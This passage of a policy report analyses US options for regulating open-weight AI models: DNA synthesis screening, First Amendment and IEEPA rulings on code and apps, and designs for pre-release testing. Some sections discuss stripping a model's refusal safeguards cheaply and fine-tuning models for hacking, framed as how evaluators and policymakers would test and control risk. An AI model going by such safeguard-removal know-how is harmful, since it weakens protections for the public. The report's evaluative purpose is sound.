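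NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test the screeners in less than a year and without assured funding. If it falls behind, suppliers will have no standards to certify against. The policy has existed for only a month, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only recipients of federal grants. A privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to pay for it with a federal grant, so the policy helps against such a person mainly if suppliers decide to screen every customer. Large suppliers with many university customers may do that, because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen, and it can charge less than its competitors if it doesn't. Hopkins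 (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements could also spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That argument is stronger for a rule that covers the whole market than for one that covers only grant recipients.

The gap exists because a president can attach conditions to federal grants but needs a statute to impose duties on every DNA company in the country. A later president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

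Screening has support that restrictions on models lack. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. AI companies have an interest in a control that burdens another industry, but the DNA manufacturers who signed would bear that burden themselves. Responsible suppliers already pay for screening and would like their competitors to do the same.

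Members of both parties have introduced bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The merged bill would have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences and give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

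## Court rulings on orders that restrict code and information

No US court is known to have ruled on whether the government can restrict the publication of model weights. The closest cases concern encryption software in the 1990s and the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in 2020. Two appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, though one of them later withdrew its opinion. Three trial judges blocked Donald Trump's restrictions on the apps, two of them because the emergency law he used has an exception for information. The Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress against TikTok in 2025, and in 2026 it rejected Trump's use of the same emergency law for tariffs. These rulings leave presidents largely free to decide what the government buys and tests, but an order that stopped Americans from publishing or hosting weights would be much harder to defend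 without a new law.

### Clinton's encryption order

Encryption software scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as munitions, because foreign armies and criminals could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. In November 1996, Bill Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996). He explained in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996) that he relied on IEEPA, the emergency statute for foreign transactions, because the ordinary export control law had expired in 1994.

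Clinton wrote that officials must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any "informational value". He therefore told them not to treat it as "technology", the export rules' term for technical information. A president could make the same argument about model weights, since most people download a model to run it.

Clinton also anticipated the objection that restricting an American product achieves little if foreigners can get a similar one elsewhere, which is now raised about open models. He determined that exports could do harm even then, and that courts could not review the facts about foreign products without exposing classified information. Officials could consider foreign products but did not have to. A president who copied this approach for model weights would be trying to keep courts from reviewing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond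 that of models already available.

### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in source code that filled less than four printed pages, and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of the three. Bernstein sued, and after President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, Bernstein challenged that department's rules too. Those rules treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the author kept foreigners from reaching it. They also required a licence to export the code on a floppy disk, but not in a printed book.

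Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with him, two to one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999), the majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. The majority replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function.

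The licence requirement was a "prior restraint" because people had to get permission before they spoke. Courts distrust such schemes and generally require a decision within a short, fixed time and prompt review by a judge. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application, but it could then refer the matter to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Officials judged only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard that let them refuse almost anything.

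Judge T. G. Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He pointed out that most people want to use it and have no interest in discussing it. The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

In September 1999, the full appeals court voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2003. Lawyers can still use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

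Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over programs he wanted to post for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court, but an appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They also said that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, and that courts should consider what code does when they judge the government's reasons for restricting it. Because Commerce had just amended the export rules, the judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

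*Junger* is still binding on federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Under the January 2000 amendments, people could publish encryption source code online without waiting for a licence if they notified the government. In 2021 Commerce dropped the notice requirement for most published code. The courts therefore never made a final ruling on Clinton's argument about function.

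### IEEPA and its exception for information

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use this power for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign company's assets or banning trade with it.

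Congress has limited the president's power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in ways that matter for software. Since 1977, presidents have been barred from using IEEPA to restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress added an exception that bars presidents from using the act to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", whether "directly or indirectly". In 1994, Congress extended the exception to information in any format and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to a list of examples that already included publications and films. The exception does not cover some exports that export control law already restricts.

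### The orders against TikTok and WeChat

On August 6, 2020, Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps. TikTok, a video app owned by ByteDance, had more than 100 million American users. WeChat, Tencent's app for messages and payments, had about 19 million. Trump said China's government could use the apps to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. He gave the commerce secretary 45 days to list the prohibited transactions.

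Commerce's lists barred app stores from distributing either app, American companies from providing internet hosting that helped it work, and developers from using its code in software in the United States. If officials applied the same terms to Kimi K3, Hugging Face could not distribute it, cloud companies could not run it, and Anysphere could not build it into Cursor.

WeChat users sued before the restrictions took effect. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity that used WeChat to serve more than 400 people, many of them elderly and with little English. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the ban because the users had raised serious First Amendment questions. WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) reported that she accepted that the government's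 security interest was significant but found little evidence that a complete ban served it. The government appealed. In *USWUA v. Trump Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2020), the users replied that the government could not defend the ban as a purely commercial regulation when its effect was to shut down a communications platform.

The courts in the TikTok cases relied on IEEPA instead. In *Marland v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020), three people who earned money from TikTok videos challenged the restrictions. Judge Wendy Beetlestone found that the videos were informational materials, like films and photographs. The government said it was regulating only deals between businesses and that any burden on users was incidental. Beetlestone replied that Congress had added the word "indirectly" to the statute to stop presidents from making that argument.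 She looked at the restrictions' effect, which was to cut more than 100 million Americans off from each other's videos and from those of 600 million users abroad.

In December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Judge Carl Nichols also blocked all the restrictions, considering the government's goals as well as the effect. Trump and the Commerce Department had written that they wanted to keep Americans' data from reaching China and stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. Because the data included users' text, images and videos, Nichols reasoned that the government was trying to control communications and information by restricting business deals.

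Both judges discussed a 1991 case that shows the limits of the exception. A businessman wanted to go to Cuba to buy political posters, but the government had effectively banned travel there. He may have needed the trip to import the posters, but he lost because the travel ban was meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and had little to do with posters.

The government's best argument was that the exception would create an "IEEPA-free zone" where a dangerous foreign company could escape regulation because its product also carries speech. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) describes the injunction in *Marland* as extraordinary because it blocked a president's use of national security emergency powers. The objection has some force because almost any internet service carries information, but Congress wrote the exception broadly and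 could narrow it.

The appeals courts never settled the matter, because Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021. All three rulings were preliminary decisions by trial judges, so other courts do not have to follow them.

### The Supreme Court's rulings of 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok again argued that this violated the First Amendment, but in January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It found that the risk of China collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users justified the law, and did not rely on concerns about propaganda.

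*Garland* gives a president only limited support for restricting open weights. Congress had passed a new law in that case, so IEEPA's exceptions did not matter and the government was in the strongest of the three *Youngstown* categories. The reasoning about data also does not apply well to open weights, because a copy of Kimi K3 on an American company's own servers does not by default send anything to Moonshot. ByteDance could have kept TikTok running by selling it, but a sale would not free Moonshot from restrictions on weights it has already released.

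In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Court reasoned that IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but a tariff is a tax, and Congress has always been explicit when it delegates the power to tax.

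The six justices gave different reasons for the ruling. John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before a president uses a power of great economic or political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergencies. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

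The decision does not stop a president from using IEEPA to ban foreign products. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute allows. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissenters' point that nobody in the case disputed that a president could embargo all goods from a country. So a president probably can't charge American companies a fee for each query they send to a Chinese model, but might be able to ban the queries if the exception for information does not apply.

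The major questions doctrine could be a bigger problem for an order against American developers. The three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but all of them have applied it to domestic policy. If a president interpreted the Defense Production Act as allowing him to license model releases, at least six justices might require clearer authorization from Congress.

### Whether weights are speech

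The argument for protecting weights builds on *Junger*. Researchers publish weights so that others can study a model, test its safety and build on it, and some examine the numbers directly to work out how the model produces its answers. Under this argument, a model's ability to perform tasks would not remove the protection, because encryption code performs tasks too. Weights could be seen as scientific communication that needs a computer to interpret it, much as a musical score needs a trained reader.

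The government's best reply is that both encryption opinions depended on people being able to read source code. A cryptographer can read Snuffle and follow how it works, but nobody can learn an idea by reading the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1 405B. On this view, weights are closer to object code, and releasing them is more like distributing a machine than explaining how it works. A developer can still publish a paper about a model, and even the training code, while keeping the weights private.

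The government has the stronger argument here for ordinary downloads, though not necessarily for a researcher who publishes weights as part of a scientific result. But winning this argument may not decide a case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could likewise accept or assume that weights have some protection, as the Supreme Court did in *Garland*, and then consider the government's reasons for restricting them.

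A restriction aimed at function would probably face intermediate scrutiny. As Martin explained in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly and materially reduce it. The restriction also could not limit much more speech than necessary.

The evidence on misuse would then matter a lot. The British hacking tests would help the government justify restricting a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which is well above the best open one. They would help less with an American model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because attackers already have Kimi. The laboratory trial on biology found no clear effect, and a judge might ask why the government had not first required every DNA supplier to screen customers' orders.

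Courts would also examine a licensing rule's procedures. A president might tell Commerce to remove weights from the export rules' exclusion for published material and to review each release for its effect on national security. If Commerce reused the procedures from the 1990s, the rule would have the same faults that the *Bernstein* panel found. Commerce could draft a better rule, with a published capability threshold, a 30-day deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. Classified thresholds like the NSA's would make that harder, because a developer can't easily challenge a standard it isn't allowed to see.

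An outright ban on a particular release would be even harder to defend in court. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Damage from published weights may well be irreparable, but it would depend on what other people later did with the model, so the government would struggle to prove that it was certain or immediate.

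### Whether weights are informational materials

A file could count as informational material under IEEPA even if a court gave it little protection as speech. Opponents of a restriction would point to the 1994 amendment, which covers information in any format. In *Marland*, the Pennsylvania court also relied on an earlier distinction between mass-produced material, which a president cannot restrict under IEEPA, and material custom-made for one buyer, which a president can restrict. Published weights are mass-produced, since everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same file, but a version that Moonshot fine-tuned for a single American bank would be custom-made.

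The government would answer that Congress listed things people read, watch or listen to, such as films, photographs and news feeds. A model can produce text, but people value it for its ability to do work. A hacking agent can run for hours without showing anyone text, which makes it hard to compare with a magazine. If every digital file counted as information, the exception would also protect malicious software, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. The report that accompanied the 1994 amendment described the amendment's purpose as protecting information covered by the First Amendment, so a court that saw weights as mainly functional might reject both the statutory and the First Amendment arguments.

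If weights do count, the result may depend on which judge's approach a court follows. For example, a president might bar American cloud companies from doing business with Moonshot and give distillation as the only reason. Under Nichols's approach, the government could say that it was punishing a company for taking American technology, and that any loss of access to Moonshot's weights was incidental. Under Beetlestone's, the court would ask how much access Americans had lost. If they could still download the weights and run them elsewhere, the order might survive under either approach. An order that also barred anyone from hosting or downloading the weights would look much more like the TikTok restrictions.

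The wording of an order could decide whether it survives a court challenge. If a president justified a restriction with the concern about Chinese Communist Party talking points raised in the AI Action Plan, challengers could use the reasoning in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* to argue that controlling information was one of the order's goals. An order based only on hacking or hidden backdoors would be easier to defend, but the government would need evidence that the particular model had those problems.

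### American publishers, Chinese publishers and hosts

An American developer has the strongest legal position. It has First Amendment rights, and IEEPA gives a president little authority if no foreigner has an interest in the weights. A president would have to treat the upload as an export on the grounds that people abroad can download it. But under the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning, cutting American speakers off from a foreign audience still burdens their speech. An export rule would also limit what Americans could get, because a developer can't easily put weights on a public website for Americans only.

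Moonshot has a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and because IEEPA was written to cover property such as a Chinese company's. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it, and WeChat's users, not Tencent, won in California. A university laboratory that studies Kimi K3 could bring a similar case. Its claim would be weaker in one respect than Elaine Peng's in the WeChat case, because the laboratory could switch to another open model, while her clients had no practical substitute for WeChat.

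An order against American hosts is the most likely to reach a court, since hosts are easy to find and have money at stake. The government could defend it as regulation of a commercial service, but the Commerce Department made the same argument about TikTok's hosting companies and lost. It is also unclear whether IEEPA, which applies to property in which a foreign party has an interest, covers the weights at all. Moonshot probably has an interest in every copy of its model if it keeps the copyright and enforces a licence. The foreign interest becomes hard to identify when a developer releases a model with almost no conditions and an American company retrains it.

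### Likely outcomes for different orders

The table gives rough predictions, since the most relevant rulings are preliminary, withdrawn or about other products.

| Kind of order | Likely legal basis | Main objection | Prospects without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agencies to test models or publish warnings | The president's control of agencies | Few | Secure |
| Stop agencies and contractors from using certain models | Control of agencies; purchasing law | Contract terms may go beyond the government's needs as a buyer | Mostly secure |
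| Require developers to report tests before release | Defense Production Act | The act may lapse; companies may object to forced disclosure | Probably secure while the act is in force |
| Ban dealings with a named Chinese developer | IEEPA | Americans may lose access to information | Contestable, with a fair chance |
| Ban American companies from hosting Chinese weights | IEEPA | The exception for information; rights of hosts and users | Contestable, and weaker |
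| Require a licence to publish American weights | Export control law | Prior restraint | Contestable, and weak without deadlines and court review |
| Ban American developers from publishing weights at all | No obvious statute | No authority; free speech | Likely to fail |
| Charge a fee for using Chinese models | IEEPA | The 2026 tariff ruling | Likely to fail |
| Make hosts liable to customers for a breach | No obvious statute | A president cannot create a right to sue | Likely to fail |

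The last row covers the 2025 draft that would have made hosts of Chinese models accept liability for breaches. A customer who sues a hosting provider relies on a contract, state law or an act of Congress, and a president can't add a new ground for suing by executive order.

Under the 2019 order on technology supply chains, Commerce could allow a company to host Chinese weights only if it signed a promise to compensate its customers. A company that broke the promise would owe the government penalties under IEEPA, and its customers might be able to enforce it as a contract. But the condition would have the same legal weakness as a hosting ban, because Commerce can attach conditions only to something it has the power to prohibit.

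A president has more freedom when the government is the customer. An agency could refuse to buy from any provider that does not accept liability for breaches involving a Chinese model. That would protect the agency and perhaps influence the provider's other contracts, but it would not help a private hospital whose supplier has no federal business. Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a law to cover the hospital.

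## Decisions a new order on open-weight models would have to make

By early December 2026, no US president had signed an order limiting the release of open-weight models. Anyone drafting an order on their risks would have to decide which models to cover, whether to act before or after release, who tests a model and what happens after a bad result. Voluntary testing would help most with new American models. A ban on hosting would mostly affect ordinary businesses. Better defences are the only measure that reduces the harm from copies people already have. Proposals published since 2025 range from legally protecting open-weight developers to letting the government block unsafe models. No agency has published a draft of such an order, so the drafting advice and the assessments of the three designs below are original analysis, except where a source is named.

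### The measures compared

In the latest federal restriction on a Chinese developer's models, the Department of Homeland Security issued a notice on October 20 telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The notice also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, but it does not apply to national security systems or private businesses. It names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it would not have stopped a government website from using an Alibaba model, as Reuters found one doing in September.

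The department used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of agencies recommends an order and the supplier gets 30 days to respond. Officials can then adopt the recommendation, change it or drop it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. A supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the notice.

| Measure | Whom it bound | Trigger | Legal basis | Treatment of open weights | Fate |
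|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton's encryption order, 1996 | Exporters | Nonmilitary encryption | IEEPA | None then; posting source code online could need a licence | Eased in January 2000 |
| TikTok and WeChat orders, 2020 | App stores and hosts | Two named apps | IEEPA | None involved | Blocked by judges, revoked in 2021 |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Developers | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Defense Production Act | Same reports as closed models | Revoked in January 2025 |
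| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Exporters of closed weights | 10^26 operations | Export control law | Excluded | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Draft order on hosts, 2025 | US hosts of Chinese models | Chinese origin | None reported | Hosts liable for breaches | Never signed |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Secret cyber benchmark | President's control of agencies | Order silent; framework excludes them | In force, framework unpublished |
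| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | One company | Two named models | Probably export control law | None involved | Lifted after 18 days |
| Super intelligence accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Frontier models | None | No specific test | Signed |
| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Civilian agencies | One named developer | Supply chain purchasing law | Covers products built on them | In force |
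| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal research money | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Grant conditions | Works whichever model a customer used | Taking effect in stages |
| Rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres | Significant computing for Chinese companies | Export control law | Slows future models only | In force |

The binding measures still in force all regulate related things, such as federal purchases, chips or DNA, rather than the models themselves. The government has not had to defend any of them in court. The two measures that came closest to controlling publication, Clinton's order and the restrictions on the apps, both had legal problems under the First Amendment or the exception for information.

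### Defining the covered models

Computing power is the easiest test to apply, but it works badly for modified copies. If the computing used to train the original counts toward a copy, a student who fine-tunes a huge model to write sonnets has to file a report. If only the new training counts, someone who fine-tunes the same model for hacking does not have to file one.

A test of capability avoids this problem, but the definition has to include the number of attempts. Suppose a model becomes covered if it completes any attack on a test network, and its true success rate is 10%. The chance that it fails every time, and so escapes, is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each attempt:

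- ten attempts: 0.9^10 ≈ 35%
- 29 attempts: 0.9^29 ≈ 5%

AISI's estimate for a full-length run with GLM-5.2 was about $46, so 29 attempts would cost around $1,300. There is little reason to stop at ten. (The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.)

Country of origin is a sensible test for backdoors, censorship or dependence on Beijing, but not for how well a model can hack. It is also hard to apply, because companies fine-tune, compress and distil Chinese models until it is difficult to say where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out.

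Naming a company is clearer, but the wording can still leave room for dispute. A Senate bill to remove DeepSeek from executive agencies covers "the DeepSeek application" and successors from its parent company, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency running the weights on its own servers could argue that it does not use the application. The Homeland Security order deals with this by also covering third-party products.

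The best combination is probably to use computing power to decide who has to test, test results to decide what happens next, and origin to set purchasing rules. This would still miss small models that hack unusually well, so a drafter could also cover any model whose developer finds that it hacks better than the best open model.

### Acting before or after release

A delay is useful only before the weights are public. After that, export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The likely chokepoints are companies that users or developers still depend on, such as chip suppliers, cloud providers and model-sharing sites.

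Developers sometimes sell access to a model before publishing its weights, which gives testers time to assess it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights, and American and British testers published their assessment on the seventh day. They did not need Moonshot to join any scheme. A new order could tell CAISI to keep staff and computing ready for these periods, which would cost little and raise few legal problems. But testers cannot freely fine-tune a model through its developer's website, and a developer could avoid early testing by launching the service and the weights on the same day.

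Delaying the release of an American model's weights also does little to slow attackers once foreign open models have caught up. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee report that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open model in September and found that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. If that pace holds, keeping an American model's weights private for a year would delay attackers by about five months and American open-weight developers by twelve.

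### Testers and fine-tuning

The order would have to specify who modifies the model before testing and how large a budget to assume an attacker has. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Any test that leaves the safeguards in place therefore underestimates what an attacker with a fairly small budget can do.

A sensible protocol would test two versions of the model. For the first, testers would spend about $5,000 on removing refusals. For the second, they would spend perhaps $1 million on training the model on hacking problems and giving it the software tools a professional would use. These figures are illustrative, but specifying a budget stops a developer from assuming a weak attacker. A biological test would also have to give a filtered model relevant papers to work from.

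The developer is best placed to do the expensive fine-tuning, since it already has the computers and the people. CAISI could repeat a sample of the work and choose some of the tasks itself. If the developer hands weights to the government, the government would need good security to prevent theft. Theft matters less when the developer is about to publish the weights, but it matters a great deal if the tests show that the developer shouldn't publish them.

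### Results and responses

Biden's order did not specify a response to any test result. A new order could set the responses in advance, as NTIA recommended in 2024. The levels below are illustrative, and an order would need to attach real scores to them.

| Result with refusals removed | Response | Could a president order it now? |
|---|---|---|
| No better than open models already in use | Publish, and send CAISI the results | The report, probably, under the Defense Production Act |
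| Clearly better than any open model | Give defenders the model 30 to 90 days early | Only as a request |
| Regularly breaks into well-defended networks that open models cannot | Keep to hosted access or vetted users, with a review every three months | Probably needs a new law |

The first row has the rising-baseline problem that NTIA noticed. Suppose a model counts as "clearly better" if it scores more than 10 points above the baseline, and each new model improves by 5 points. If officials update the baseline after every release, no model triggers a response, even after scores have risen by 50 points. If they fix the baseline for a year, the third release triggers one.

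Under a fixed baseline, however, an American company could face a delay over a model no better than a Chinese one that attackers have already downloaded. Officials could record how the model compares with both the baseline and the models already available, and let the developer proceed if the delay would protect nobody.

### Legal authority

Voluntary testing needs no statute. An order could require reports under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The clause against licensing in Trump's June order covers only section 3. A president would have to amend that clause to add a compulsory review to section 3, but a separate order could require one without amending the clause.

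A new order on AI could also follow the model of Trump's August order on the power grid. *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the grid order covers hardware, software and remote-access services, and that it could require operators to isolate or replace equipment already in use. An AI order like this could make a utility remove a Chinese model from its control systems, even if it had downloaded the model long before. Because the order would regulate how a few operators run essential machinery, it would probably raise fewer free speech problems than a ban on hosting models. It would protect the utility from a hidden flaw in its own model, but not from an attacker who uses an open-weight model against it.

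### Modified copies

An order that covered only original models would be easy to evade, but one that also covered every model derived from them would reach thousands of harmless ones. For example, a hospital that had fine-tuned Qwen to summarise discharge letters would have to file the same paperwork as somebody building a hacking tool.

The purchasing order shows the problem in practice. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A product using it probably falls under the ban as a third-party product. But most of the risks the department listed, such as collecting users' data and storing prompts in China, come from DeepSeek's own apps and servers. Only the warning that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses would apply to a copy running on servers in the United States. Agencies also have to find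 such products, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party versions a major tracking challenge.

A new order would do better to attach duties to what a person does with a model. Someone who publishes a copy trained to hack, or one with its safeguards deliberately removed, could have the same duties as a developer, while someone who fine-tunes a model for billing would have none. This is fair but hard to enforce against anonymous users, and researchers also have good reasons to publish copies without safeguards.

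### Defenders and researchers

The Homeland Security order gives agencies 60 days to request an exception in writing, with a "compelling justification". Bot Mutiny notes that the order was originally dated July 24. If the 60 days ran from that date, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the public notice, though agencies may have received the order before the notice.

A written request for an exception is also too slow for a federal security team responding to an incident, as Hugging Face was last July. CAISI has a related problem because it is part of a civilian department and its job includes running DeepSeek's models to test their capabilities. A new order should include standing exemptions for incident response and for testing on isolated machines, and require a record afterwards.

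Researchers need similar protection from export rules. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For example, US rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, so a company might need a licence before its international safety team could test the company's own model.

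### Review dates

AISI's estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of how fast a threshold goes out of date. Between reviews, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 4.7):

- three months: about 1.6 times
- six months: about 2.4 times
- a year: about 5.9 times

Reviewing the threshold once a year would be too slow. Three months is shorter than the lag between closed and open models, so with quarterly reviews officials could see a new ability in a closed model and revise the threshold before an open model had it.

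Agencies often miss deadlines, and the DNA screening policy came 15 months late. The order should therefore specify what happens to a threshold if its review does not take place. If the old threshold stays in force, it will gradually cover ordinary models that pose little added risk. If it lapses, developers are free to publish, and officials have a reason to finish the review on time. It seems better to let thresholds lapse if they delay a release, and to keep them in force if they only require a report.

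### Three designs tested on three models

These decisions can be combined into very different orders. The first design below extends voluntary pre-release testing to open models. The second restricts the hosting and federal purchase of Chinese models. The third relies entirely on patching software and screening DNA synthesis orders, with no limit on release.

The first of three test cases is an American company about to publish a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. The second is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone in the world has been able to download since November. The third is a copy of an open model that an anonymous user has trained for hacking and posted on Hugging Face under a new name. No known source has made this comparison, so the verdicts are inferences from the tests and rulings described earlier.

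| Design | American model about to be published | Chinese model already downloaded | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Defenders get a head start if the company takes part | Officials can measure the risk but not reduce it | Little effect |
| Limits on hosting and purchase | None, if the limits cover only Chinese models | Fewer businesses use it; attackers keep theirs | Sites can remove it; users can repost it |
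| Patching and DNA screening | Some flaws are still open on release day | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed |

**Voluntary testing.** The American company could give the government its model for 30 days, then give banks, utilities and software makers another 60 to fix the flaws it finds. This would be a real benefit and would delay the company's release by three months at most. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* gives a likely reason why officials excluded open models from the August framework: anyone can remove the safeguards, making a review "pretty toothless". That is true of a review of the safeguards, but testing what the model can do without them would still be useful because it would show in advance roughly what a modified copy could do.

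The scheme would also have to be triggered by the developer's own results before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says that exempt open models may face review later if their capabilities jump, but a review would come too late to help if officials noticed the jump only after release. The scheme would still depend on the developer's goodwill, and a company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason not to take part.

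**Hosting and purchase.** Limits on hosting and buying open-weight models would mainly affect people who comply with them. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 costs $50. A company generating a billion tokens a month would pay $870 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50,000 for Fable 5, though Fable 5 is a much better model. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, cut its AI spending nearly in half after it began using GLM-5.2 and Kimi.

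An American hosting ban would barely affect attackers. The House committees cite reports that hackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. A ban would not affect an attacker who used DeepSeek's own service or a private machine abroad, and it could make attackers inside the United States harder to find by pushing them onto private machines.

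Removing the modified copy from Hugging Face would be worthwhile, but the effect would be temporary. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Purchasing rules work better and are the part of this design worth keeping.

**Patching and screening.** Patches and DNA screening work whichever model somebody uses, so this is the only design that lowers the risk from all three models. It also has the strongest legal basis.

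Defences against misuse are slow to put in place and incomplete. If an American company published a model's weights on Monday, attackers could start using it to search for software flaws that afternoon, before any patches were ready. The defences also don't fully cover old hospital equipment or privately funded DNA buyers, and they don't help with hidden backdoors or dependence on Chinese suppliers.

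The first and third designs work better together because testing before release identifies flaws and a clearinghouse gets the patches to the people who need them. Restrictions on Chinese models add some protection for government systems and critical infrastructure, but the case for a general hosting ban is weak on current evidence.

### Proposals from researchers

Few people who have written on the subject want either a complete ban or no policy at all. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for technical safeguards, preparation across society and new standards. They estimate that the performance gap between the best open and closed models is about 15% and say it may continue to close. Users can remove many safeguards, and Chinese developers can ignore American standards, but preparation still helps when those measures fail. This makes their proposal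 more robust than one based on safeguards alone.

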